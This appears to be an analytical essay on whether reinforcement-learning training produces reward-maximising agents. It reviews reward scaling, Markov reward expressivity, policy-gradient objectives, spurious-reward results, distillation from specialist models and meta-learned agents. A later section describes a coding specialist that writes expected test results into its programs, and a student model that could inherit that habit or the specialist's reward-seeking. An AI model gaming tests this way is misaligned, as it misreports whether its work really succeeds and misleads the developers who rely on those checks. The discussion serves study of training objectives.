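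The weights matter when tasks compete for the same parameters. Suppose a small network can score either 100 on task A and 20 on task B, or 60 on A and 50 on B. With equal weights, the first policy has the higher total, 120 to 110. If points on B count double, the second does, 160 to 140. A training system that keeps changing the weights according to the policy's skill has no fixed ranking of these two policies.

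This reply is right about ideal policies, but scaling also affects whether training gets near them. When trained on true scores without PopArt, the 57-game network learned almost nothing on at least half of the games. Lack of capacity probably isn't the reason, because with PopArt a policy network of the same size played most of them well. Van Hasselt and colleagues found a scaling problem even when each game had its own network, so that games couldn't compete for parameters. Without clipping or PopArt, typical gradient sizes differed between games by more than six orders of magnitude, so no single step size worked for all of them. Clipping reduced the range to almost four orders of magnitude, and PopArt reduced it to less than two.

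Developers may rescale rewards just to make learning work, even if they have a fixed set of weights for the tasks in mind, so rescaling alone doesn't show that they lack a utility function. Unlike rescaling, clipping can change the best policy within a game, however large the network is.

The reply also works less well when several rewards score the same answer. A large network can learn both *Pong* and *Ms. Pac-Man*, but no network can write an answer that is both very short and very detailed. Developers have to decide how much each quality is worth, even if they normalise the rewards. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) calls GDPO "a form of implicit reward weighting" for this reason, and says that conflicting preferences can still interfere with each other's updates.

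### Tasks that no reward can express

Adding up weighted rewards also assumes that each task has a suitable reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues consider tasks that a designer defines by specifying which policies are acceptable, by ranking policies, or by ranking whole courses of events. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. A reward is Markov if it depends only on the current step.

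One example is a grid on which Bob may go in any direction as long as he never changes it. A simpler case has two states with two actions each. Alice wants Bob to choose a different action in each state, but doesn't mind which action he chooses in which state. If both policies that do this earn the maximum reward, then both actions must be optimal in both states. Choosing the same action in both states is then also optimal, although Alice wanted to rule it out.

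Abel and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward function or establish that none exists. They ran one on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, so the failures aren't limited to contrived examples. A richer description of Bob's situation can help, however. In the grid, if the state includes the direction of his first move, the reward can penalise any later change of direction. The full paper, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), leaves to future work how a reward affects what Bob learns along the way.

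Bowling and colleagues start from preferences over whole courses of events, or gambles over them, and ask when a Markov reward can express these preferences. They prove that it can do so exactly when the preferences meet five conditions, whether the preferences belong to the agent or to its designer. The first four are the standard ones for having a utility function, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced:

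- Completeness: any two options are comparable, even if they turn out equally good.
- Transitivity: preferences never go round in a circle.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

The fifth condition concerns time. If the same event t comes before two possible futures, it must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. The utility of t followed by a future h is then

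u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

This is the usual discounted sum, except that the discount can depend on the event. Alice's two-state task breaks the fifth condition, because the action Bob takes in the first state reverses which action is better in the second, and no discount factor between 0 and 1 can reverse a preference. Without the fifth condition, a reward function still exists, but it may have to depend on the entire history.

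Some ordinary engineering goals violate the other conditions. Suppose a taxi company wants the highest profit for which the average safety margin is at least zero. Route A earns 4 with a margin of 0, route B earns 10 with a margin of −1, and route C earns 2 with a margin of +1. The company prefers A to B because B is unsafe. But if it uses C for half of its trips, it prefers B for the other half, because B and C average a profit of 6 with a margin of 0, while A and C average a profit of only 3. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use an example with the same structure to show why constrained goals don't always fit the reward hypothesis.

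### Goals with several parts

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) question whether goals should have to meet these conditions. Completeness, for example, requires comparing a walk on the beach with breakfast, or happiness with justice, and some philosophers think such things have no common measure. Abel et al. don't reject the reward hypothesis, but they want researchers to know what they give up when they write a goal as a reward, and to consider other ways of describing goals.

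If Drexler's "incommensurate" means that two things can't be compared even in principle, Atari scores are a weak example. Researchers routinely compare them by measuring each against a human player's score. But the games don't define how many points in one are worth a point in another, so somebody has to choose a conversion rate.

In their reply to *Reward is enough*, Vamplew and colleagues argued for separate rewards for separate objectives. A weighted sum of rewards can rule out a balanced policy. Suppose one taxi policy scores 10 for safety and 0 for punctuality, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. If the weights add up to 1, the third policy always totals 4 and one of the others totals at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the third. But a single reward can favour it, for example if the reward after each trip equals the lower of the two scores. The objection therefore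 counts more strongly against adding rewards together than against using a single number. Separate rewards would let developers see the trade-off before deciding, but developers would have to combine the rewards at some point, because a policy-gradient update needs one advantage for each action.

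## What quantity a training algorithm optimises

Once developers have chosen a reward, an algorithm uses it to change the network. The basic policy gradient increases expected reward on average, but the algorithms people use in practice differ from it. Some increase a different quantity, and some don't consistently increase any single quantity.

### A missing discount factor

The exact policy gradient for a discounted return uses the discount factor twice. It weights the update for an action at step t by the discounted rewards that follow, then multiplies that update by γᵗ because later steps contribute less to the return from the start of the episode. Most implementations leave out γᵗ. At γ = 0.99, it would shrink the update for an action 500 steps into a game to about 0.7% of its size, so the policy would learn very little about late play.

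*Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) proves that the update without this factor is not, in general, the gradient of any function.

If an update is the gradient of some function, the change in that function between two points can't depend on the route between them. In Nota and Thomas's example, the policy makes up to two choices. It moves on to the second state with probability p or ends the episode, and in the second state it earns 1 with probability q or nothing. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.5, and both p and q rise from 0.5 to 0.9. The changes implied by the update add up to 0.46 if p rises first but 0.38 if q rises first, so the update isn't the gradient of any function. Without discounting, both routes give 0.56, which is the true increase in expected reward. Nota and Thomas's own proof instead compares second derivatives, which would have to match if the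 update were a gradient.

Such an update could still lead to a good policy, but in another of their examples it leads to the worst one. The policy has a single parameter, so it must choose action A with the same probability in every state. In the first state, A earns 1 and B earns −1. In the second, A earns −2 and leads to a reward of 100, while B earns 2 and leads to a reward of −100. Always choosing A would earn 99 in total, but the update leads to always choosing B, which earns −99.

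With γ = 0, the discounted return contains only the first reward, so A is still the better choice. But the usual update gives the second state full weight. In that state, B's immediate reward is 4 higher than A's, which outweighs A's advantage of 2 in the first state, so every expected update makes B more likely and the total return approaches −99. Nota and Thomas used γ = 0 for simplicity, and say that similar examples exist for long tasks with γ at 0.99 or higher.

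They also checked eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library. All eight omitted the factor, but only one of the accompanying papers mentioned this, and two made false claims about the gradient. The theorem doesn't cover every detail of these algorithms, some of which also change the update in other ways. It also doesn't apply when γ = 1 or when an episode has only one step, because omitting the factor then makes no difference.

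### Learning values from other estimates

A similar problem affects temporal-difference learning, a common way to train value estimates. Suppose a network estimates the value of one state as 10 and the next as 20, with a reward of 1 in between and γ = 0.9. The learner computes a target of 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19 and raises the first estimate towards it. Gradient descent on the squared gap between the estimate and the target would also lower the second estimate, but the learner treats the target as fixed, even though it depends on the same network. Researchers call this a semi-gradient update.

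*Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) outlines a proof that the update isn't the gradient of any function, even for a simple linear estimate. *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (2026) notes that such updates can oscillate or diverge.

However, Nota and Thomas acknowledge that when linear temporal difference learning uses the current policy's own experience, it settles under standard conditions on an estimate whose error is at most a fixed multiple of the smallest possible error. *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (2020) helps to explain this by showing that the average update makes reliable progress towards the minimum of a particular quadratic function, even though it usually doesn't follow that function's gradient.

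### Easy and hard prompts

Language models usually receive one reward for a whole answer, without discounting, so the missing factor doesn't matter. Their training algorithms still differ in what they increase. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, studied rewards that are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They showed that several popular methods climb an objective of the form

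J = average over prompts of h(p)

where p is the model's probability of answering a prompt correctly and h is an increasing function that depends on the method. The slope of h determines how much a small increase in p is worth.

| Method | h(p) | Slope at p = 0.01 | Slope at p = 0.5 | Slope at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic policy gradient | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling | log p | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |
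| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 10.05 | 2 | 10.05 |

Rejection sampling discards the wrong answers and trains the model to imitate the correct ones. It gives much more weight to hard prompts than the basic method does. GRPO gives extra weight to both very hard and very easy prompts, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is small in both cases.

These figures assume that the model gives many answers to each prompt. With eight answers, the slope for rejection sampling at p = 0.01 is only about 7.7. A group of eight contains no correct answer about 92% of the time, and the algorithm then skips the update.

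Suppose a change to the network raises p from 1% to 2% on one prompt but lowers it from 50% to 47% on another. Expected reward would fall, but the objectives for rejection sampling and GRPO would both rise. If p rose from 98% to 99% on the first prompt instead, only GRPO's objective would rise. Two methods can therefore favour different policies even when they use the same rewards.

All three objectives have the same best policy if there is only one prompt, or if the network is flexible enough to answer every prompt perfectly. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any transform of p over p itself. They point out that algorithm designers usually justify such weights as a way to reduce noise in the updates, but the weights also change the objective.

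### The penalty for moving away from the starting model

Developers often add a penalty for changing the model too much. According to Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, its purpose is to prevent reward hacking and keep the model's language fluent. The objective becomes

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the starting policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. It is the average of log(π/π₀) over the new policy's answers.

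The policy that maximises this objective gives each answer y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Suppose two actions start out equally likely and earn rewards of 1 and 0, with β = 1. Their weights are e and 1, so the ideal policy chooses the better action 73% of the time and the worse one 27%. This policy scores 0.62 on the penalised objective, while one that always takes the better action scores 0.31. With β = 0.1, the ideal policy chooses the worse action about 0.005% of the time.

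The starting policy also matters. If it chose the better action once in a thousand times, the ideal policy at β = 1 would choose it about 0.27% of the time. The ideal policy would never choose an action that had zero probability under the starting policy, whatever the reward.

With this penalty, even perfect training wouldn't produce a policy that maximises reward. The objective also isn't an expected utility over answers, because it depends directly on the policy's probabilities as well as the results. An expected-utility maximiser never ranks a gamble between two outcomes higher than both of them, but this objective ranks the 73–27 mixture higher than taking either action for certain.

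### Training with random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics language model, with randomly assigned rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when correct answers earned the reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and that Qwen's gains largely disappeared on problems from the 2025 AIME competition.

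If rewards are random, every policy has the same expected reward, so the average update of the basic policy gradient is zero. In the earlier two-choice example, suppose the policy chooses A 62% of the time. A reward for A raises the parameter by 0.38, and a reward for B lowers it by 0.62. A gets rewarded more often because the policy chooses it more often, but B's larger updates cancel this out. Any consistent improvement must come from something other than an increase in expected reward.

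Shao's group attributes Qwen's improvement under random rewards to clipping, which limits how much one update can change a word's probability, here to the usual 20% or so of its current value. A word with a probability of 0.9 could then rise to 1, while one at 0.01 could rise only to 0.012. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* argues that clipping can therefore favour behaviour that is already common, which for Qwen included writing code to help solve problems. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* notes that the share of answers that used code rose from about 65% to over 90%, and that accuracy rose along with it.

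*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) suggests instead that the model had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while a Llama model managed 3.8%. On a benchmark of new problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also found evidence in the trained network that random rewards activated memorised answers. Accuracy rose slightly on a newer benchmark too, but the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, so the model may just have learned the expected answer format.

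Neither explanation covers all the results. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the clipping bias is too small to matter and attributes the gains partly to the strength of the starting model, which makes fewer mistakes for random rewards to reinforce. Mao and colleagues found their gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model couldn't have memorised. In another experiment, they replaced the training questions with random text. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never went above 23%, which fits their suggestion that the prompt brings out useful behaviour. But gains from random rewards are unreliable. Across 12 checkpoints from one stage of the model's training, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8.

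Clay and colleagues found that the choice of prompts also matters. They replicated Qwen's improvement with a narrow set of mathematics prompts, but with a broad set its accuracy rose only slightly on one benchmark and fell on another. Even with the narrow set, OLMo 3's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 86% to about 32%, while its scores on general knowledge and following instructions dropped by only two or three points. Clay and colleagues suggest that likely answers receive more random rewards because the model gives them more often. The two-choice example shows that this can't explain a consistent drift under the basic update, so clipping or the accumulated effect of noisy updates must also contribute.

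Some of the gains may appear only because the baselines were weak. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat its starting model when the starting model is given better prompts. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question still open because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping rules.

### Whether approximate ascent is enough

Someone who calls training reward-maximising could accept all this and reply that updates only need to move roughly in the direction of higher reward. Nota and Thomas agree that an update can increase an objective without being its gradient, and that methods that omit the factor work well in practice, though nobody knows exactly why. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the usual update as a biased estimate of the gradient of the undiscounted return, which is often what developers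 care about. All of Davis and Recht's objectives increase if the model improves on every prompt.

This is a good reply if "reward-maximising" means that training usually raises the reward. But people also use the phrase to predict which policy will result, and approximate ascent gives much less support for that. Clay and colleagues rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation. One model produced it 3.5% of the time before training and 99.9% of the time afterwards. Another would have earned the same reward for the quotation, but it had never produced it in 10,000 attempts before training and still never did afterwards.

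The form of the reward can matter as much as its maximum. On one competition problem, rewarding only correct final answers raised a model's success rate from 3.9% to 10.2%. When Clay's group also rewarded correct intermediate steps, the rate reached 92.2%.

Scores can also rise under random rewards, so researchers need to compare against a random-reward run before attributing an improvement to the reward.

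### Selection and control

Even an algorithm that optimised expected reward perfectly wouldn't necessarily act in the world to bring reward about. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, describes two kinds of optimisation in *Selection vs Control*. A selection process tries many options, gets feedback on each, and outputs a good one. A control process has only one path through the world, and each action affects what it can do next. Demski's main example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which can't try many routes and keep the best.

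Training a policy in a simulator is mostly selection. The learner tests parameter settings, and a bad game wastes only computing time. Demski notes that researchers originally thought of reinforcement learning as a way for an agent to learn while acting, but now often use it to produce an agent for later use. A learner used this way can increase expected reward without ever evaluating ways to change the process that assigns it.

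The distinction is less clear for a system that learns while in use. Demski discusses the multi-armed bandit, where a learner repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. The machines don't change, so the learner could treat each pull as a test, as a selection process would. But it also keeps the winnings and losses from every pull, so Demski classes this as control. He adds that a clever search algorithm is itself partly a controller, because it has to choose what to try next with limited computing time. Some search algorithms also model how good the untested options are likely to be. A training system that planned its own experiments like this would be closer to an agent than one that just follows the local gradient.

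Selection can also produce controllers, which may themselves contain a selection process. A chess program has only one chance to play each game, but it searches through many possible moves before making one. A thermostat controls temperature without search. Training that selects for reward could produce a policy with or without an internal search.

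## How generalist agents are trained and where reward enters

A policy can learn hundreds of tasks even when its loss, the quantity that training reduces, doesn't include reward. It can also receive rewards as inputs, which the Atari network did not. Methods for training generalist agents differ in whether they include reward in the loss and whether they give it to the policy as an input.

| Training method | Reward in the loss | Reward in the policy's input |
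|---|---|---|
| Imitating recorded experts | No | No |
| Imitation conditioned on return | Only as something to predict | A target return and past rewards |
| Learning values for many tasks | Yes | No |
| Reward-conditioned learning | Yes | The weights of the reward function |
| Distilling specialists into a student | Not in the student's loss | No |
| Meta-learning | Usually | Past rewards |

### Imitating experts

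*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) presents Gato, a DeepMind network that plays Atari games, captions images, chats and stacks blocks with a robot arm. Gato handles all these tasks as sequences of tokens. Training raises the probability Gato assigns to the next token in the recorded data whenever that token is text or an action.

Most of the recorded actions came from specialist agents trained on single tasks by reinforcement learning. Reed's team found it effective to keep only episodes with at least 80% of the expert's return. If the expert return is 100, an episode scoring 79 is left out, while episodes scoring 81 and 100 count equally. This is like a single round of rejection sampling on other agents' behaviour. Reward affects which data are used but doesn't appear in the loss or in Gato's input. Gato infers which task to do from a demonstration in its prompt.

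Gato reached more than half of the expert's score on over 450 of 604 control tasks, but specialist agents beat it on Atari. It scores well because it imitates agents whose training selected for high scores. Reed and colleagues chose imitation for simplicity and saw no reason in principle why they couldn't train the same network with reinforcement learning.

Later generalist agents also learned from examples. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) fine-tunes a pretrained model on successful attempts at robotics, gaming and computer-use tasks. *RoboCat* (2023) uses a picture of the desired result to tell a robot what to do, so the input contains a goal but no reward.

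### Asking for a high return

Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 41 Atari games in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, using records of both weak and expert play that contain the screen, the return still to come, the action and the reward at each step. The network learns to predict the returns, actions and rewards in these sequences, and its loss doesn't favour high returns over low ones.

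The preference for high returns comes from the code that runs the network. In the original Decision Transformer, according to *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025), a person sets the target return. Lee's version has the network estimate how likely each return R is, and then multiplies that probability by

exp(10 × (R − lowest return) / (highest return − lowest return))

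where returns range from −20 to 100. The code samples a target from the adjusted probabilities, and the network predicts an action that fits it. Developers could reverse the preference by changing a sign in this formula, without retraining the network.

This procedure doesn't necessarily maximise expected return. Suppose half the recorded players chose A, which always gave a return of 50, and the other half chose B, which gave 100 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Always choosing A would earn 50, and plain imitation would average 30. With the adjustment, the agent would choose B about 87% of the time, because only B ever led to 100, and its average would fall to about 15.

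The method still worked well on Atari. The network averaged 126% of human level over the middle half of its scores, compared with 101% for its training data. It beat plain imitation in 31 of the 41 games, but agents trained on single games did best.

### Learning values for many tasks

Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* why practitioners had avoided learning values for many tasks at once. Tasks had unequal reward scales, which PopArt corrects for, but their updates also often pulled shared parameters in opposite directions, and sparse rewards made learning harder still. Developers therefore trained agents to imitate recorded expert behaviour, or trained a separate agent for each task and combined the agents afterwards.

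Nauman's group made direct training work with a much larger value network, a learned code that identifies each task, and a loss that is less sensitive to the size of the returns. They also divided each task's rewards by the highest return achieved so far, so the relative weight of the tasks' rewards changed as the agent improved, as it does with PopArt. They tested the method on 283 simulated tasks, training a separate network for each group of tasks. The multi-task networks matched or beat strong single-task agents, and on one set of humanoid robot tasks they did so with 40 times fewer updates. Most of the improvement came from the larger value network.

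The Atari agent was trained with a form of Q-learning, so it normally takes the action with the highest predicted return. In *IMPALA*, by contrast, the value estimate doesn't affect the choice of action. "Maximises reward" describes the Q-learning agent better than it describes Gato, but if someone changed the scoring rule after training, the agent's frozen network would keep using its old predictions.

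### Reward as an instruction

Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, give the policy a description of its reward function. A walking robot's reward might be

r = w₁ × speed − w₂ × energy used

During training, the robot acts under one standard pair of reward weights, but the system stores speed and energy use separately. For about half of the examples in each update, it recalculates the reward with different weights, which range from a quarter to four times the standard ones in the main version of the method. The policy and the value network both receive the weights as input. After training, a developer can raise w₂ to make the robot use less energy when walking, without retraining. Measured with the standard weights, these policies also learned faster than policies trained on those weights alone.

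These weights work like an instruction. The policy acts on their description of what should score well and can't observe how the robot is actually scored. If a developer entered one set of weights and scored the robot with another, the frozen policy would follow the weights it was given. It is therefore more like an agent that follows instructions than one that tries to find out what its grader rewards.

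### Merging specialist language models

Several language-model reports describe training specialist models by reinforcement learning and then combining them into a single "student" model. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) uses twelve specialists, *Motif 3* (2026) uses seven, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses two, one for reasoning and agentic tasks and the other for helpfulness, safety and conversation. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 also combines many specialists this way.

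Developers can instead train one model by reinforcement learning on all the domains together, but this is hard to balance. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) says that joint training has to reconcile competing updates, while training on one domain after another can make the result depend on the order. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) reports that even careful balancing didn't easily produce a model that was good in every domain.

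The student answers a prompt, and the specialist for that domain supplies its probabilities for each token of the answer. Updates then move the student's probabilities towards the specialist's. Because the student writes the answers, it gets guidance after its own mistakes, which it wouldn't get from copying finished answers. Motif 3's developers switched off automatic grading at this stage, so no reward entered the student's objective.

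For example, a student might give two possible words a probability of 0.5 each, while the specialist gives them 0.9 and 0.1. If we score each word by the logarithm of the specialist's probability divided by the student's, the first word scores +0.59 and the second −1.61. Using these scores instead of the reward in the policy-gradient formula makes the student more likely to choose the first word. The same kind of algorithm that increases reward can therefore increase the student's agreement with the specialist.

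Drexler pointed out the need to rescale rewards, but training signals can also need rescaling when a student learns from teachers' feedback instead. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) finds that feedback on following instructions varied several times more than feedback on mathematics and dominated the student's updates. Dividing each domain's feedback by its spread helped, but similar fixed weights worked about as well. *Open-MOPD* (2026) also attributes imbalances to differences in answer length and in how far the student lags behind each teacher.

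The order can also be reversed. *Do as the Romans Do* (Chang, Kyi and colleagues, 2026) splits the rewards of several agents into a shared part and individual parts. In one small game, the agents collect different materials, but all lose reward for stepping on lava. The method trains a generalist on the shared part, then fine-tunes it for particular goals. The generalist therefore learns from a reward that none of the original agents received separately.

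### What the student maximises

A student can optimise reward indirectly. In the penalised objective from the previous section, the ideal policy gives an answer y a probability proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β). If a specialist were exactly this policy, π\*, the student's distance from it would be

KL(π ‖ π\*) = constant − (1/β) × [expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)]

Reducing this distance increases the penalised reward that the specialist was trained on, although nobody calculates a reward for the student. KMed's method uses the difference between the log-probabilities that the specialist and its base model assign to an output y. For an ideal specialist, this difference is r(y)/β plus a constant, so it encodes the reward function.

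Students trained to match specialist models can learn the specialists' faults along with their skills. If a coding specialist learned to write expected test results into its programs, a student could pick up the trick without ever being tested. Fixing the faulty test after the specialist's training wouldn't stop the specialist from passing on the habit. The student's training selects for agreement with its teachers, which leads to high reward only to the extent that the teachers earn it.

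The student might also inherit reward-seeking. If a specialist writes about its grader while it reasons, training encourages the student to write similar things, and it may come to act on them. But if two specialists with different motives always gave the same probabilities, they would have the same effect on the student's training. The student's motive would then depend on something else, such as what it had learned before.

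This recipe also weakens the argument that varied training selects for reward-seeking. That argument assumes that a single policy earns rewards on many kinds of task. Here, each specialist is rewarded only in its own area, and the student works in every area but may receive no reward. Some selection pressure remains, because one area can involve many different graders. Beam's agentic expert, for instance, covers a broad range of work. The argument's assumption still holds when developers train one policy on all domains jointly.

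### Policies that observe reward

Branwen objected to Turner that training can produce a network that itself learns from reward. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained networks of this kind. At each step, the network receives its previous action and reward as well as an observation. Its memory lasts for several episodes of the same task and resets when the task changes. Training increases the total reward over all those episodes, so the network can benefit from exploring in early ones. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as slow learning in the parameters combined with fast learning in the memory.

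In one test, the network had 100 pulls to divide among ten slot machines with unknown payout rates. It won 83.5 times on average, compared with 49.9 for random choice and 82.8 for an approximation of the Gittins index, a method that is optimal for a closely related problem. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, it won 438.9 times and the Gittins method won 463.7. Duan's group then trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins method, and it performed as well as that method. The original network's shortfall therefore came from its training rather than its architecture. The imitation result also shows that a policy can learn to adapt to rewards even if the loss used to train it doesn't include reward.

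DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA), described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), extends this approach to a simulated 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. AdA has to work out the rules for how objects interact, some of which are hidden. One rule might be that a yellow sphere and a black cube are both replaced with new objects when they come close together. AdA gets reward only while the task's goal is satisfied. Its inputs include the screen, a description of the goal, any visible rules, and its previous action and reward.

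AdA gets one to six attempts at each training task. Each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds, and AdA remembers the earlier ones. Its training system prioritises tasks at the edge of its abilities. For the first four billion steps, AdA also learns to match the action probabilities of a smaller network trained with reinforcement learning, so its training combines reward with distillation.

AdA was tested on 1,000 new tasks with its parameters frozen, and extra attempts improved its score on over 80% of them. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players, although the humans complained of lag. It typically tried different combinations of objects until it found one that worked, then repeated the solution more efficiently. But it failed a task that people could solve, which required using one object as a tool to move another.

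### Whether adapting to reward is seeking it

The slot-machine player comes close to seeking reward. It has to track which machines pay and use this to choose the next one. If an experimenter falsified the reward input so that a poor machine appeared to pay well, the network would probably switch to it, because it has no other evidence of success. It therefore pursues the observed signal, at least within the kind of task it was trained on. But it doesn't need to represent the process that produces the signal, and none of its actions can interfere with that process.

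AdA is harder to classify because it also receives a description of the goal. It may treat reward as evidence about hidden rules, as something worth getting, or both. Rewards and goals always agreed in its training, so its good performance doesn't show which it would follow if they conflicted. Experimenters could find out by giving it a reward for an outcome that doesn't satisfy the stated goal.

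A policy that adapts to reward is therefore not necessarily reward-seeking. It can use reward as evidence of how to complete its task, much as a student can use exam marks to find out what to study. If it follows the reward signal even when doing so no longer helps it complete the task, that is much stronger evidence that it seeks reward. These policies observe their rewards, so they could in principle run Cohen's experiment with the camera and the piece of paper, but none of their training tasks involved testing where rewards come from.

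### Learning to plan without seeing reward

A language-model agent may also adapt to feedback that isn't reward, such as search results or error messages. *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) studies a task in which a model can use noisy tools, at a penalty, before guessing a hidden answer. The model sees the tools' results but not the reward, which only the training system receives.

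Say the model is 80% sure that the answer is A, and each tool is right 75% of the time. One result pointing to B would only lower the probability of A to 57%, so the model would still answer A. A planner that looks one step ahead would therefore find no benefit in using a tool. But two results pointing to B would make B more likely, and answering B only in that case raises accuracy from 80% to about 86%. A planner that looks further ahead will use the tools if the penalty for using them is small enough.

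Models rewarded for the final outcome behaved most like the best possible planner, while those rewarded for immediate progress behaved most like a planner that looks one step ahead. When Wu and colleagues gave each action more credit for later progress, the models' choices moved from one-step planning towards full planning. A small pretrained language model fine-tuned on text descriptions of the tools showed the same contrast, including when the descriptions were reworded in ways it hadn't seen.

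The models tracked the evidence about equally well under the different rewards, so the rewards mainly changed how they used it. Wu and colleagues compared the models' behaviour with a few candidate algorithms, and they caution that they can't say which algorithm the models run internally. The tasks were also small, and the language model was given the tools' error rates. Even so, the results show that training can produce behaviour close to reward-maximising planning in a policy that never observes its reward.

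### Drexler's forecast of separate components

Drexler made his forecast partly because he doubted that a single objective could cover very different subjects, and developers who train specialists separately have had much the same difficulty. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), each of five specialists was best in its own domain and weaker than others elsewhere. Nauman and colleagues' 2025 results are evidence against his doubts about direct training, but only for simulated control and games.

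Drexler was less successful in predicting what developers would deploy. They often train components and then merge them into a single network. *Strong Starts*, for example, combines the specialists' parameters before distillation. The merged model may still work inside a larger system with other software, as Drexler now emphasises. But users of the merged model no longer have separate specialists with limited tasks, so they lose whatever safety that separation provided.

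## What developers and automated search select for

In any training system, developers or a search program decide which rewards, algorithms and finished models to keep. If those decisions served a single numerical objective, reward maximisation could be a fair description of this selection process, even where it misdescribes the trained policy. The clearest cases are experiments in which researchers specified the objective for selection and used a search program to optimise it.

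### Choosing a reward for a limited learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, took evolution as their model. Animals don't learn from a reward for reproductive success itself. They learn from food, water and play, which evolution made rewarding because they tended to help. In the formal version, a designer has a fitness function F that scores the whole history h of an agent's life. The optimal reward function is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness:

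r\* = argmax over r of E[ F(h) | the agent learns from r ]

The expectation covers all the environments the agent might face. The designer searches over reward functions, and the agent then learns a policy from whichever one it gets.

In the first experiment, the agent lives in a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Eating stops its hunger for one step, which adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing, but the agent can't eat while it is thirsty, and after a drink its thirst returns with a probability of 10% at each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, giving agents 75,000 steps of Q-learning. This one led to the highest fitness:

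| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Many reward functions did better than the best one that depended on hunger alone, and all of the better ones penalised a hungry agent for also being thirsty. The size of the penalty mattered. The best penalty was 0.04, the difference between the two values in the top row. Some reward functions made quenching thirst so attractive that the agent ate too little.

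A penalty for thirst helps because an agent rarely gets to eat early in training. If food and water are five steps apart, an agent that walks straight from the water to the food can still eat on arrival about 59% of the time. An agent that wanders for 50 steps can eat on arrival about 0.5% of the time, so a reward only for eating would give it almost nothing to learn from.

In the second experiment, the agent had to open boxes to get food, and in one version there was no food for the first half of its life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions made opening a box slightly less unpleasant than doing anything else while hungry. The agent therefore practised opening empty boxes and was ready when food appeared.

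In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues distinguish the objective reward, by which the designer judges behaviour, from the reward built into the agent. They treat a well-chosen built-in reward as a way to compensate for the agent's limited computing resources. A learner with unlimited experience and computing power wouldn't need this help, because it could pursue the objective reward perfectly. The designer does have a reward-like objective in these experiments, but does better by giving the agent a different one.

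### Shaping rewards without changing the best policy

Extra rewards for intermediate steps can also backfire. In the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) recalls a simulated bicycle that was supposed to ride to a goal. It got a reward for moving closer and learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward again on every lap.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to avoid this. The developer gives each state s a "potential" Φ(s), such as an estimate of how near it is to the goal, and adds this to the reward for moving from s to s′:

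F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

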